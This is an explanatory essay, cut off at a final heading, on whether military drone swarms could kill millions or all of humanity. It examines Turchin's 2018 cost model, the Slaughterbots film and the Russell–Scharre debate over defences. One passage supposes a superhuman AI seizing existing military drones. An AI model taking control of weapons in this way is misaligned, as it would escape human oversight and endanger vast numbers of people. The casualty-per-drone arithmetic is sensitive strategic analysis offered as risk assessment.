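# Why today's military drones could not wipe out humanity, and at what point drone swarms would become a global catastrophic risk

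## What counts as a global catastrophe, and what counts as a drone swarm

A drone is an aircraft with no crew on board, flown by a remote pilot or by its own software. Armed forces use drones to watch an enemy, disrupt radio signals and attack. Russia and Ukraine have both used them in very large numbers since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Many of these drones are cheap, and many attack by flying into their target and exploding.

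Drones are cheap and can be used in large numbers, so they might one day be able to kill on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war. In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* (2018), Alexey Turchin looked for the point at which drones become a danger to the whole world, somewhere between the drones of his day, which plainly could not cause human extinction, and imaginable ones that could. He cited a calculation by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas that 50 billion poison-carrying machines, each with about the mass of an aphid, would fit into a single suitcase and be enough to kill everyone. Nobody has built such machines. Turchin concluded that swarms alone would probably not end humanity, but that autonomous weapons could help cause a collapse of civilisation in a new world war.

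The answer depends first on how many deaths make a global catastrophe, and on that the literature disagrees by a factor of several hundred.

### Four levels of harm

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a world scale. In the 2008 essay collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astrobiologist Milan Ćirković exclude events that kill 10,000 people or do $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake, but include those that kill 10 million people or cost $10 trillion, even if some region escapes unharmed. They saw no need to set an exact cut-off between those two points.

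Bostrom and Ćirković left open exactly how many deaths make a global catastrophe. This matters little for most of the risks that this field studies, because an engineered pandemic or a large asteroid would exceed any reasonable threshold. But *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) points out that military AI could plausibly kill hundreds of thousands or a few million people and no more, which falls within the range that Bostrom and Ćirković left open. The paper therefore defines a global catastrophe as an event or a series of directly connected events that kills at least one million people within minutes to several years, across at least several regions of the world. A war that killed a million people inside one country would not qualify, however many drones the armies used, so whether drones could cause a global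 catastrophe depends as much on their range as on their number.

Others set the threshold far higher. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of research on what could kill everyone, notes that the Global Challenges Foundation uses a tenth of the world's population. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the economist describes a forecasting exercise that used the same share, with a time limit of five years. A tenth of humanity is now about 830 million people. An attack could therefore pass the threshold Maas and colleagues chose with less than one eight-hundredth of the deaths that Karger's requires.

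Four levels keep these cases apart: 1 million deaths, 10 million deaths, the death of most of humanity, and extinction. To turn them into shares one needs the present population. JIRCAS's *The Changing Global Population Landscape* (2026), from a Japanese institute for agricultural research, gives about 8.3 billion for July 2026, while the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) has 8.2 billion. (The two figures differ by some 100 million people, ten times the death toll that Bostrom and Ćirković require.) With the higher figure:

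| Level | Share of humanity killed | People left alive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million deaths | 0.012% | 8.299 billion |
| 10 million deaths | 0.12% | 8.29 billion |
| Most of humanity | more than 50% | fewer than 4.15 billion |
| Extinction | 100%, or nearly | none, or too few to recover |

The steps between the levels are very uneven. Going from 10 million deaths to half of humanity multiplies the toll by about 415. Going from half of humanity to all of it only doubles the toll, but is probably the hardest step.

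ÓhÉigeartaigh's review provides two useful comparisons. The 1918 influenza killed 17 million to 100 million people, or 1 to 5% of humanity, which passes the second level but falls far short of the third. For a nuclear war between Russia and the United States, one group of modellers estimates more than 5 billion deaths, mostly because smoke from burning cities would dim the sun for years and ruin harvests. Another group expects much less soot and a milder outcome. A virus copies itself from person to person and smoke spreads around the planet without anyone steering it, whereas a drone directly kills only the people it reaches. Drones could also kill indirectly by wrecking power stations or food supplies, but the number of deaths would depend on how long the damage lasted and how well people coped.

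To cause human extinction, ÓhÉigeartaigh writes, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in all the environments where people live and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. People's efforts to understand the threat and respond to it would also have to fail. Researchers often discuss extinction alongside existential risk, a wider term that also covers a collapse from which humanity never recovers even though people go on living. In the narrower sense that matters for drones, an extinction-level threat is one that could kill everyone or leave too few people for humanity to recover.

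A few thousand survivors could in time revive the human species, according to Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he estimates that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. The forecasting exercise that Karger describes set its threshold for extinction at 5,000 survivors. Reducing a population of 8.3 billion to that level would mean killing about 99.99994% of people. Vermeer's team studied nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change, but not drones. It thought nuclear weapons would fall short of causing extinction partly because people are too numerous and too widely scattered for anyone to target them all, and that reason applies at least as strongly to drones.

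These levels don't measure how likely the event is. Baum (2009), in his review of Bostrom and Ćirković's book, explains that risk ordinarily means probability multiplied by magnitude, but that global catastrophic risks are those of the highest magnitude, whatever their probability. How many drones it would take to kill ten million people is a question about magnitude. Arithmetic is much less useful for judging whether any government would build that many and order their use against civilians.

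### Drones, mass launches and swarms

Most of the drones that matter here are of two types. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers through its onboard camera and usually destroys in the attack. A long-range attack drone is larger, flies hundreds of kilometres to its target and does not come back. The best-known example is the Iranian-designed Shahed, which Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Insect-sized aircraft exist only in laboratories. Turchin mentions the RoboBee, which weighed 0.08 grams and could not carry a useful computer or battery when he wrote.

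The two types of drone in service involve a trade-off between numbers and range. Factories can make small drones in huge numbers, but someone has to bring them close to their targets. Long-range drones cover the distance on their own, but they cost more, and their size makes them easier to see and shoot at.

People use the word "swarm" for almost any large group of drones. Tyler Jackson, a US Air Force officer writing for the European security think tank CEPA, reserves it for drones that communicate and adjust to one another in flight, for example to keep their distance and divide up targets. He argues that press reports of Russian "swarms" are misleading because the drones arrive together and dive at one target without coordinating. He expects Russia to develop true swarms, however, and describes an Iranian army programme with the same aim. Turchin uses the word more loosely for 31 homemade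 drones that attacked a Russian base in Syria, but he gives no evidence that they coordinated. The neutral term for many drones sent at once is "mass launch".

Coordination lets a swarm hit more targets than the same number of uncoordinated drones. If 1,000 drones each pick one of 1,000 targets at random and never miss, each target has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of escaping, so the launch hits roughly 632 targets. A perfect swarm, in which no two drones choose the same target, hits all 1,000. In this example, coordination increases the number of targets hit by a factor of about 1.6, which is useful to a commander but small compared with the gap between one million deaths and four billion. A swarm may gain more against defences by spreading out or arriving from several sides, but that advantage is harder to quantify. Still, a very large mass launch can do more harm than a small swarm,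 so the lack of perfected swarming does not rule out a global catastrophe.

### From remote control to full autonomy

A pilot steers a remotely controlled drone until impact, so the attack usually fails if defenders cut the link between them. With last-mile autonomy, a person still chooses the target, but software steers the drone for the final seconds, when jamming is often strongest. An autonomous weapon also chooses the target itself. The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from its operator. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) treats this definition as the model for what it calls the standard view, which many states and campaign groups share. The group of government experts that discusses these weapons in Geneva has agreed on similar wording for lethal systems.

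A weapon can meet the American definition even if a person is watching it and can step in. Specialists describe the level of human control by the person's place in a decision loop. A person "in the loop" has to approve each attack, while a person "on the loop" can stop an attack but need not approve it. If everyone is "out of the loop", the weapon acts on its own.

The standard definition does not require artificial intelligence, or even a computer. Landmines satisfy it, as Lundgren and Wood observe, and so do missile interceptors. Maas and colleagues trace weapons that need no guidance after launch back to Second World War torpedoes that homed in on sound. Lundgren and Wood consider the standard definition too broad to be the only one, and they would keep a corrected version as a base to which lawyers or engineers add the details they need. Narrow definitions are worse because they can make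 it easy to deny having autonomous weapons. Britain's Ministry of Defence used to reserve "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any.

The broad definition is good enough for counting deaths, but it leaves out important differences between weapons. A landmine selects its victim, in a crude sense, but cannot travel to anyone. A remotely controlled FPV drone can travel, but it normally needs its own pilot for the whole flight, so the supply of trained pilots limits how many an army can fly at once. An autonomous drone can travel to its victim without a pilot, which is why writers on catastrophe concentrate on it, even though drones under human control do most of the killing in present wars.

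### The number of drones for each death

A single sum connects drones to deaths:

deaths = N × r × s × h × k

The number of deaths is N × r × s × h × k, where N is the number of drones, r is the share of them that an attacker can bring near people, s is the share of those that survive faults and defences, h is the share of the surviving drones that hit, and k is the number of deaths per hit. The value of k can be above one for a large warhead in a crowded place, and below one because many hits only wound. The number of drones needed per death is therefore 1 / (r × s × h × k).

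As an invented example, suppose that 80% of the drones get near people, half of those survive, half of the survivors hit, and each hit kills one person. Each drone then accounts for 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2 deaths on average, so a million deaths would take 5 million drones. If each of the three shares were halved, to 40%, 25% and 25%, each drone would account for 0.025 deaths, and a million deaths would take 40 million drones, eight times as many.

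An estimate of the threshold can therefore be far too low even if it only slightly overestimates the drones' effectiveness at each step. Turchin's simplest model is the extreme case. It sets every share to one and assumes one death per hit, so it requires only one drone for each person on Earth. Turchin himself calls the model oversimplified.

Defences affect s through the interception rate, which is the share of attacking drones that defenders shoot down or divert. If no drones fail because of faults, raising this rate from 50% to 75% halves the number that get through, so the attacker needs twice as many for the same result. Raising it from 98% to 99% has the same effect. Each percentage point therefore matters more when the rate is already high. For example, a third fewer drones get through at a reported interception rate of 90% than at 85%.

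The shares are also unlikely to stay fixed as an attack grows. Defenders can run out of ammunition, so s rises with the size of the raid. Once people know what is happening, they also take shelter, leave the cities or put up barriers, which lowers r and h. This second effect should get stronger as the death toll rises, because the survivors are increasingly people who are hard for drones to reach. An imagined campaign that used five drones per death in its first week could need thousands per death for the last scattered communities. Nobody has measured this, but multiplying an early ratio by 8.3 billion would almost certainly underestimate the number of drones needed for extinction.

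Wartime records seldom list the shares separately. They give the number of drones that one side built or launched and the number of people those drones killed or, more often, the number of casualties, which includes the wounded. Dividing the number of drones by the number of deaths or casualties gives the combined effect of all the shares. This ratio depends on local conditions, and would probably be much lower for a city with no defences than for soldiers dug in behind nets and jammers.

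## Alexey Turchin's 2018 estimate of the drones needed to kill everyone

Turchin, who works at the Science for Life Extension Foundation in Moscow, estimated the cost of his simplest model, which assigns one drone to each person on Earth. Each drone would destroy itself in its attack, so it could kill at most one person. He rounded the world's population up to 10 billion and set aside the question of motive. At the time, the trading site Alibaba sold small drones with a camera for 30 dollars, so the aircraft alone would cost 300 billion dollars, which he considered too expensive for both terrorists and superpowers.

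A drone of this kind flies for about ten minutes and covers 1 or 2 kilometres, so something larger has to carry it close to its victim. Turchin expected these carriers to cost more than the drones themselves. He concluded that the drones of 2018 posed no global risk, and then asked what might change within about ten years.

### The price of one drone per person

Turchin thought a superpower would build such a weapon only if it took a fraction of the military budget. He set a safe upper limit of 100 billion dollars, based on the largest projects of the day, such as the new American ballistic-missile submarines, which cost more than that over several years. With one drone for each of 10 billion people, the limit allows 10 dollars per drone.

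Turchin thought a price of 10 dollars per drone was attainable, because drones share many parts with smartphones, the cheapest of which already sold for 20 dollars. Unit costs also fall as output grows. Using a standard calculator for this effect, he found that a thousandfold rise in output cuts the cost of each unit sevenfold, or about 18% for each doubling. He reasoned that a drone that retails for 20 dollars probably costs less than 10 in bulk, and that a sevenfold cut would bring this to around 1.3 dollars. At that price, 100 billion dollars would buy about 77 billion drones. He therefore judged that the superpowers could afford tens of billions of drones within their military budgets.

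The paper describes 300 billion dollars as insurmountable in one part and 100 billion as affordable in another. A factor of three is a thin margin for a conclusion about human extinction, and the higher figure is hard to call impossible. The United States spent more than 600 billion dollars on its armed forces in 2018, so a 300-billion-dollar programme spread over five years would have taken about a tenth of each year's military budget. Turchin accepts that states spend more in dangerous times, and notes that the Soviet Union built around 100 times as many nuclear weapons as it would have needed to do unacceptable damage to an undefended United States. If the aircraft really cost 30 dollars each and never failed, money alone would not rule the project out.

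The 30-dollar price is the weaker number. In the national security essay *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, Choussat (2026) puts the price of drones in current wars at about 500 dollars each and notes that 75% of some types never reach their targets. At that loss rate, each death would take four drones even if every drone that got through killed someone. The table applies these figures to today's population of 8.3 billion and counts only the cost of the aircraft. The last column is a hypothetical case in which each death takes 100 drones.

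| Price per drone | 1 drone per death | 4 drones per death | 100 drones per death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1.30 | $11 billion | $43 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| $10 | $83 billion | $332 billion | $8.3 trillion |
| $30 | $249 billion | $1 trillion | $25 trillion |
| $500 | $4.2 trillion | $17 trillion | $415 trillion |

Only three of the twelve cells fall below Turchin's ceiling, and all three need drones that cost 10 dollars or less. At wartime prices, the ceiling rules out one drone per person, but it rules out much less at lower levels of harm. At 500 dollars each, 100 billion dollars buys 200 million drones, or 20 for each of 10 million deaths. Whether 20 would be enough depends on more than price.

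### Five objections turned into conditions

Turchin then considered five common objections to the idea that drone swarms could threaten the whole world. He granted that each was partly true and turned it into a condition that would have to be met before swarms could pose such a threat.

| Objection | Condition for a global risk |
| --- | --- |
| Drones are expensive | A basic drone costs less than 10 dollars, perhaps less than 1 |
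| Superintelligence will arrive before anyone can build large swarms | Superintelligence comes at least several years after engineers have fitted AI of self-driving-car quality into a small drone |
| Drones cannot fly far | Range exceeds 1,000 kilometres, possibly with the help of carriers |
| Protection is easy | Drones can get through defences and outnumber their targets |
| Nobody would build a vast drone army and use it on civilians | Cheap mass production meets an intense conflict or arms race, a cyberattack or a mistaken command |

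Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people. In the paper's abstract, the drones must cost less than 1 dollar, a stricter limit than in the body.

Turning objections into conditions is useful because it replaces a dispute about whether the danger is real with a list of things to watch. The weakness is that all five conditions have to hold at the same time, and the same machine has to meet both the price and range conditions, but Turchin mostly argues for them one by one, with a different machine in mind each time.

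The clearest conflict in the estimate is between price and range. A critic commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* noted that micro drones costing about 100 dollars have a range of only around 100 metres. Consumer drones that can fly 1 to 8 kilometres cost several hundred or several thousand dollars. The critic conceded that a designer who cared mainly about range could do better. But the small engines that Turchin mentions as a way to extend flights cost between 100 euros and 345 dollars at the time, at least ten times his limit for the whole aircraft. He expected mass production and 3D printing to lower such prices but did not estimate by how much.

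Carriers could bring the drones within range of people, but they would add back the cost that Turchin set aside. The land outside Antarctica covers about 135 million square kilometres. A drone with a range of 2 kilometres can search at most 12.6 square kilometres around its starting point, so covering that land would take more than 10 million starting points. Most of the land is thinly settled, but an attacker who wanted extinction, unlike one who wanted a million deaths, could not ignore it. Turchin calculates that a billion drones of 100 grams each would weigh 100,000 tonnes. Only large cargo ships could carry that much, and most people do not live beside a port. The air release he cites as a sign of progress involved 103 drones. He also imagines drones that recharge in sunlight, but he gives them a range of about 10 kilometres a day, so they would need years to cross a continent and could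 not cross an ocean.

### Shelter and defence

Turchin replies to the fourth objection that good protection exists only for a few people and for a short time. A bunker can hold out for months, but in a war he expects the enemy to strike it with other weapons. He writes that people cannot survive in the basements of their houses for more than a few days. Billions would have no defence, and only a few thousand would have a good one. He assumes that killing people in warships, bunkers and military units with air defence would take hundreds of drones per death. Since such places hold only millions of people, he estimates that this adds about a billion drones, a tenth of the total.

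The claim about basements does not hold for the drones he priced, because a drone with ten minutes of battery cannot besiege a house for a day. He acknowledges this elsewhere by calling for drones that operate for days or years and cope with bad weather, but those would presumably cost far more than 30 dollars. People can also last longer underground than he supposed. In 2022 hundreds of civilians lived beneath the Azovstal steelworks in Mariupol for about two months while Russian forces bombarded it.

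His estimate also leaves out people who are neither completely unprotected nor inside military defences. These people, who may be behind closed doors, at sea, in remote valleys or simply hard to find, probably account for most of the difficulty. If they made up only 1% of humanity and each took 100 drones to kill, they would require 8.3 billion drones, as many as a model with one drone per death would need for everyone on Earth.

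Turchin also argues more generally that shields cost orders of magnitude more than the weapons they stop and always lag behind them. He bases this on computer security and defence against ballistic missiles, but neither comparison fits a light, slow aircraft well. An ordinary wall is useless against a ballistic missile but is a real obstacle to a 100-gram drone. He also finds a drawback in each of eight defences, from nets and jamming to submarines and remote islands. However, he considers them one at a time, and a town under attack could combine several.

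He may still be right about the trend. Choussat expects loss rates to fall, because constant exposure to countermeasures has pushed designers towards drones with more autonomy. But if three quarters of the drones now fail to arrive, eliminating those losses would only quadruple the number that do. That would greatly help someone trying to kill a million people in cities, but it would do little to help them find the last scattered survivors. Turchin's own list includes refuges where a few people would probably live through the attack, such as distant islands that drones may be unable to reach. If those people could feed themselves and have children, the attack would not have caused extinction as defined earlier.

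### Who would build such an army

Hardly anyone wants to kill everyone, which makes the objection about motive look like the strongest of the five, but Turchin's argument mostly doesn't depend on such a person. States might build far more drones than they need because each expects to lose most of its force to a first strike or to defences, as the nuclear powers did. A state fighting for control of the whole planet would want weapons that could reach and police every part of it, and so might governments that hunt terrorists in remote or collapsed countries. Once an army of that size existed, a hacker or a mistaken command could turn it on people its owners never meant to attack.

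This reply shows that the number of deaths need not depend on what the drones' buyer wanted, but only if the drones are already in place all over the world, can act without further orders, and have no built-in limits on where or for how long they attack. Turchin himself mentions two simple limits, switching off after ten hours and staying inside a set area. An army that feared losing control of its own weapons would have good reason to use both, and either one, if it worked, would stop a mistaken command from causing a worldwide massacre.

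### The 1 percent

Turchin concludes that drones could in principle cause human extinction if advanced AI arrives late, states build up large stockpiles, and an accidental command sends the drones against everyone. He thinks arms races, low prices and the difficulty of defence make this chain of events more likely than it first seems, and he puts its probability at 1 percent. He shows no calculation for this figure, but refers to a colour-coded scale he drew up with David Denkenberger, on which the risk is "orange".

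Turchin and Denkenberger (2017), in *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, modelled their colours on the Torino scale, which astronomers use to tell the public how dangerous an asteroid is. Orange covers risks with a 0.1% to 10% chance of causing human extinction in the next 100 years. They made the bands wide because they thought such risks can usually be estimated only to an order of magnitude at best. They gave both drones and self-replicating nanotechnology a 1% chance, the middle of the orange band on a logarithmic scale, without a calculation for either. The figure for drones is best read as a judgement that the chance is between 0.1% and 10%.

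As a rough check, if the five conditions were independent, each would need a probability of about 40% for their joint probability to be 1% (0.4^5 ≈ 0.01). At 20% each, the joint probability would be about 0.03%, below the orange band. The conditions are not really independent, because an arms race would also lower prices and extend ranges, which raises the joint probability. But the problems of shelter and distance make it hard to give those two conditions anything near 40% if the goal is to kill everyone. For extinction by drones alone, 1% is probably too high.

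### Drones as one part of a world war

Turchin thinks drones are much more likely to contribute to a catastrophe with several causes. Humanity could survive even if drones killed nine people in ten, he writes, but they might finish off a population that other weapons had already reduced. If a third world war comes before superintelligence, he expects states to use nuclear weapons, biological weapons and drone swarms. Nuclear weapons would destroy cities and hardened sites, disease would spread to remote places, and drones would reach the scattered or lightly protected people in between.

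Drones could also help to start such a war. An attacker can use them anonymously or under another country's flag, and no obvious line separates a small drone attack from a large one, so a conflict could grow quickly. A nuclear power that feared losing its weapons to a surprise drone strike might decide to act first. Turchin and Denkenberger likewise write in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* that small killer drones are more likely to add to global instability than to cause a catastrophe by themselves. The physicist Anthony Aguirre similarly argues in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* that autonomous weapons make wars more likely to start or escalate, including to nuclear war.

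This second conclusion is more plausible than the first, but much vaguer. Turchin calls the chance "much larger" than that of extinction and gives no figure. Turchin and Denkenberger estimate that a collapse of civilisation has a 10% chance of ending in an existential catastrophe. On that estimate, drones would need a 10% chance of triggering a collapse for the indirect risk to match the 1% he gives for the direct one. He also does not say how many drones a collapse would take, and his cost model cannot provide the number, because the death toll might bear almost no relation to the number of drones. A few hundred, for example, might set off a nuclear exchange that kills billions.

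### The forecasts after eight years

Some of the paper's forecasts can now be checked against events. Turchin wrote that tens of billions of small military drones could become possible in the 2020s, citing a projection of 67 million consumer drone sales in 2021 and a doubling of sales every two years. The projection came from the market research firm Tractica, whose *Consumer Drone Sales to Increase Tenfold to 67.7 Million Units Annually* projected growth from 6.4 million drones in 2015 to 67.9 million in 2021, with revenue of 5 billion dollars. That is about 74 dollars a drone, more than twice the price in Turchin's model.

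ABI Research's *Consumer Drone Shipments to Exceed 90 Million Units* (2016) made a similarly high forecast, expecting that total for 2025. But the firm's *Increasing Demand for Human-Drone Collaboration and the Maturity of 5G* (2022) reported that consumer sales had fallen markedly and forecast 3 million small drones of all kinds by 2025. Statista's *Volume of the global drone market from 2018 to 2029* estimates 8.2 million for 2024, though it leaves out military drones, anything over 5 kilograms and some toys. Part of the gap may come from what each firm counted, and cheap toys in particular could have swelled the early forecasts. Even so, doubling every two years from 67 million would have meant about 190 million drones in 2024, roughly 23 times Statista's figure.

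The shortfall affects the price argument, because the output needed for the sevenfold saving depends on where production starts. A thousandfold rise from 67 million drones a year is 67 billion, but from 8.2 million it is 8.2 billion, or about one for each person alive. A producer might still get the saving, but only after reaching that yearly output, and would pay higher prices until then.

Even at Turchin's own growth rate, consumer sales would not reach the tens of billions of drones he said were possible. Sales starting at 67 million in 2021 and doubling every two years add up to about 3.5 billion by the end of 2029. Armies would have to order the rest, and Ukraine, which relies on small drones as heavily as any country, builds them by the million. Because Turchin said only that tens of billions were possible, his forecast has not strictly failed, but it would need a military programme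 on a scale that no government has announced.

### Whether advanced AI still arrives late

Turchin presumably included the condition on superintelligence because an AI far more capable than people would matter more than any number of drones. At the time, the timeline in Turchin and Denkenberger's classification of AI risks made the condition look easy to meet. That timeline came from a 2017 survey of AI researchers and gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2061, while robotic brains good enough for military drones could appear as early as 2024. This left almost four decades in which states could build swarms.

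But about one in ten of the researchers surveyed expected human-level AI as early as 2023. At the end of 2018, Turchin wrote the first version of a paper that he later reissued as *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030* (Turchin, 2021). In the new version, he explains that reviewers had recommended removing his concrete dates. If dangerous AI arrived by 2030, drone builders would have about six years after 2024, which barely meets a condition of "several years" and leaves little time to make billions of drones.

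Nobody has built superintelligence as of late 2026, so the condition still holds. But AI has advanced faster than the middle forecast in that survey, and the drone market has grown far more slowly than Turchin projected. Both trends shorten the period in which billions of drones might exist without a more powerful AI, and make his pure drone catastrophe less likely than he thought.

In one of Turchin's scenarios, drones could still be dangerous if AI arrives early. He suggests that a moderately superhuman AI might have no time to invent new weapons and would instead take over existing military robots. The danger would then depend on how many drones armies had already built and how far those drones could fly, and distance and shelter would still be obstacles.

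## The Slaughterbots film and the proposal to class swarms as weapons of mass destruction

The word "slaughterbots" in Turchin's title comes from a short film. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit group that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, released *Slaughterbots* in November 2017. The idea came from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who showed the film that month at a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva. By the end of 2018 it had drawn more than 70 million views, according to the security analyst Zachary Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*

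In the film, the head of a fictional arms company shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and kills with a small explosive charge. Brimelow's *The short film 'Slaughterbots' depicts a dystopian future of killer drones* quotes him as saying "Nuclear is obsolete." He also claims that 25 million dollars' worth of drones can wipe out half a city. Unknown attackers later use the drones against politicians and student activists.

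Russell told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that he made the film because officials had misunderstood the danger. A senior Pentagon official had assured him that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the rogue AI of the *Terminator* films, but Russell was worried about scale. Google can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same task for each one, and he argued that weapons that choose their own targets would let killing scale in the same way. An attacker could kill more people just by buying more hardware.

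The film's price of 25 million dollars for killing half a city is realistic only if the drones are very cheap. At the wartime price of about 500 dollars each, that sum buys 50,000 drones. Each of the film's drones kills one person, so 50,000 could kill half of a town of 100,000 if none of them failed. To kill half of a city of a million, the drones would have to cost 50 dollars each. If three quarters of them never arrived, the price would have to fall to 12.50 dollars, close to the 10 dollars required in Turchin's model.

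Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) who had helped shape the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, answered the film a month later in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he called it great propaganda and "very much science fiction". He accepted that the basic technology existed but disputed four assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) reproduces: that governments would mass-produce micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence would work, that governments could not keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks.

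Russell, Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied in the same magazine in January 2018. *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), a blog post by bitwrench, quotes long extracts from their reply.

### Whether states would mass-produce them

Russell and his co-authors argued that mass production had already begun. Their example was the Switchblade, an American one-way attack drone with a wingspan of 0.6 metres, which an army could use against civilians as easily as against soldiers. They expected an arms race to make such weapons smaller and much cheaper. They thought autonomy would be the decisive step, because one operator could then launch thousands of drones instead of piloting one. Production would then rise dramatically.

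Drone production rose dramatically before autonomy became common. Ukraine and Russia now build small attack drones by the million, and people still fly most of them. According to DSHR's Blog (2024), the war had "not yet produced 'slaughterbots'" but had cut the cost of a precision strike by a factor of 10 to 100. Russell's side was right that drones would be built in large numbers, but wrong that autonomy would be the reason.

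Scharre was right about what small drones are built for, since no government appears to have built them as weapons of mass destruction. But they can easily be turned on civilians. Russian pilots in the Ukrainian city of Kherson have hunted civilians with FPV drones that their army bought for use against soldiers. The death toll has stayed far below the film's partly because each of those attacks occupies a pilot.

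The palm-sized version remains fictional. Russell told Crowder that it needed no research breakthroughs, because it would be good enough if it worked 90% or even 50% of the time. He guessed that a wartime crash project like the Manhattan Project could produce it in less than two years, but no such project seems to have taken place. Russell named mass production as the remaining barrier in Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019), and the larger FPV drones are now mass-produced.

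### Whether defences would keep up

Scharre called the idea that people would be helpless against such drones a farce. He wrote that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam or catch small drones, and that chicken wire would stop the small ones in the film. For the film's heavier drones, which break through walls, he proposed several layers of defence.

Russell knew of no effective defence. He told Crowder that the US Navy had a laser that could bring down one fairly large drone at a time, which he thought would be of little use against a big swarm. Defensive drones might work, but they would have to be almost everywhere an attacker might strike. In the reply to Scharre, he and his co-authors recalled the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. They wrote that after 40,000 bomber sorties, British countermeasures were no more than 1.5% effective,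 less than at the start.

Events since then support Scharre's view that defences would appear. Ukraine stops most of the long-range drones Russia sends at its cities. Lasers have moved from the laboratory to the field over the past decade, according to Naval Gazing (2025), a hobbyist site about military technology. According to the same site, jamming is extremely effective against civilian drones and costs almost nothing to use, but it fails against drones that are autonomous or take their commands through a cable, and these were beginning to dominate the battlefield in Ukraine. A defence can therefore lose much of its value within a few years.

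The main disagreement is about timing. Scharre told Breaking Defense that investment in countermeasures grows with the threat. That is probably true, but an attack could come before the investment produces working defenses. Weaver, a computer security researcher who also develops cheap autonomous drones, makes this argument in the online magazine Lawfare. He wants governments to fund the research now so that industry can produce anti-drone systems quickly when they are needed.

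### Defending a city

A city at peace has almost none of the protection that soldiers have near a front line. Kallenborn expects massed civilians to be among the easiest targets for a swarm because they have no sophisticated counter-drone systems. A defender also has to protect every district at all times, because the attacker can choose where and when to strike. One commenter on *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* argues that drones with a small payload can threaten far more people than other non-nuclear munitions can. On this view, drones would give a state a deterrent that ordinary bombs never did.

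The simplest defence is to be indoors. If a surprise attack hit a city of a million people when nine in ten were inside buildings, the drones could easily reach about 100,000 people. If half of those found cover in time, at most 50,000 would die unless the drones could also get into buildings, which would take many more drones for each death. These shares are invented, and an attack on a festival or a refugee camp would be far worse. Small drones cannot besiege a building, so an attacker could keep people inside for long only by sending wave after wave.

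The Blitz is better evidence for this point than for the reply. German bombers got through almost unhindered, and each carried far more explosive than any small drone could lift. Yet the campaign killed a little over 40,000 civilians, roughly one for each sortie, because shelters, evacuation and poor aim kept the death toll down. Drones aim much better, so the Blitz is a poor guide to the first hour of a drone attack. It is more useful for the weeks that follow, since it shows that a population can survive a long bombardment that its forces cannot stop.

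Scharre's chicken wire makes sense for a window or a school entrance, but covering a whole city would be far less practical. Still, in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Kallenborn imagines states hanging nets everywhere if slaughterbots became common. Nobody would do that before a first attack, but a city that had done it would be a much harder target for a second.

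### Whether terrorists could obtain them

Scharre thought governments could keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, but not the technology for turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. He noted that terrorists already drive cars into crowds, and that this technology was as hard to take away as cars. He concluded that a ban on autonomous weapons would not help with this problem.

In reply, Russell and his co-authors argued that mass-produced micro-drones would probably cost less than AK-47 rifles and would not need soldiers to carry them. They thought the Islamic State group's estimated 2015 budget of 2 billion dollars would buy millions of such weapons if the black market sold them. At 500 dollars each it would buy 4 million, so their estimate is reasonable even though the group also had to spend money running its territory. The weak point is that the black market could sell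 millions of these weapons only if some state or company had already made them.

Russell and Scharre were closer on this than the titles of their articles suggest. Russell told Crowder that a group with a few dozen drones might as well fly them by hand, and that autonomy becomes necessary only at tens of thousands. He therefore took the Chemical Weapons Convention as his model for a treaty. Many chemical weapons are easy to make, but the convention stops anyone from mass-producing them and requires companies to check who is placing large orders. A similar ban on autonomous weapons could prevent an attack on the film's scale even if it didn't stop every home-made drone.

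Non-state groups have since used drones widely but have not come near that scale. Islamic State had already carried out more than 100 drone attacks in one month during the battle for Mosul. In January 2018, 13 home-made drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria. The group responsible claimed to have destroyed an air-defence launcher, but Kallenborn found no confirmation. One of the deadliest attacks came in October 2023, when drones struck a graduation ceremony at a military academy in Homs, Syria, and killed at least 89 people. No group claimed responsibility. It would take more than 11,000 attacks of that size to kill a million people.

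Russell (2022) argued in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* that open-source AI and light onboard computers now allow people to convert camera drones into autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute's 2021 sequel to *Slaughterbots*, announced in *Special Newsletter* (Jones, 2021), depicts such weapons as a tool for any group that wants to attack a particular population. Military-grade weapons matter less than Scharre assumed, because commercial drones can do much of the same work. But his doubt about large coordinated attacks has held up so far. No terrorist group has launched thousands of drones at once, and it is still easier to kill people in a crowd with a truck.

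### Kallenborn's case for the label

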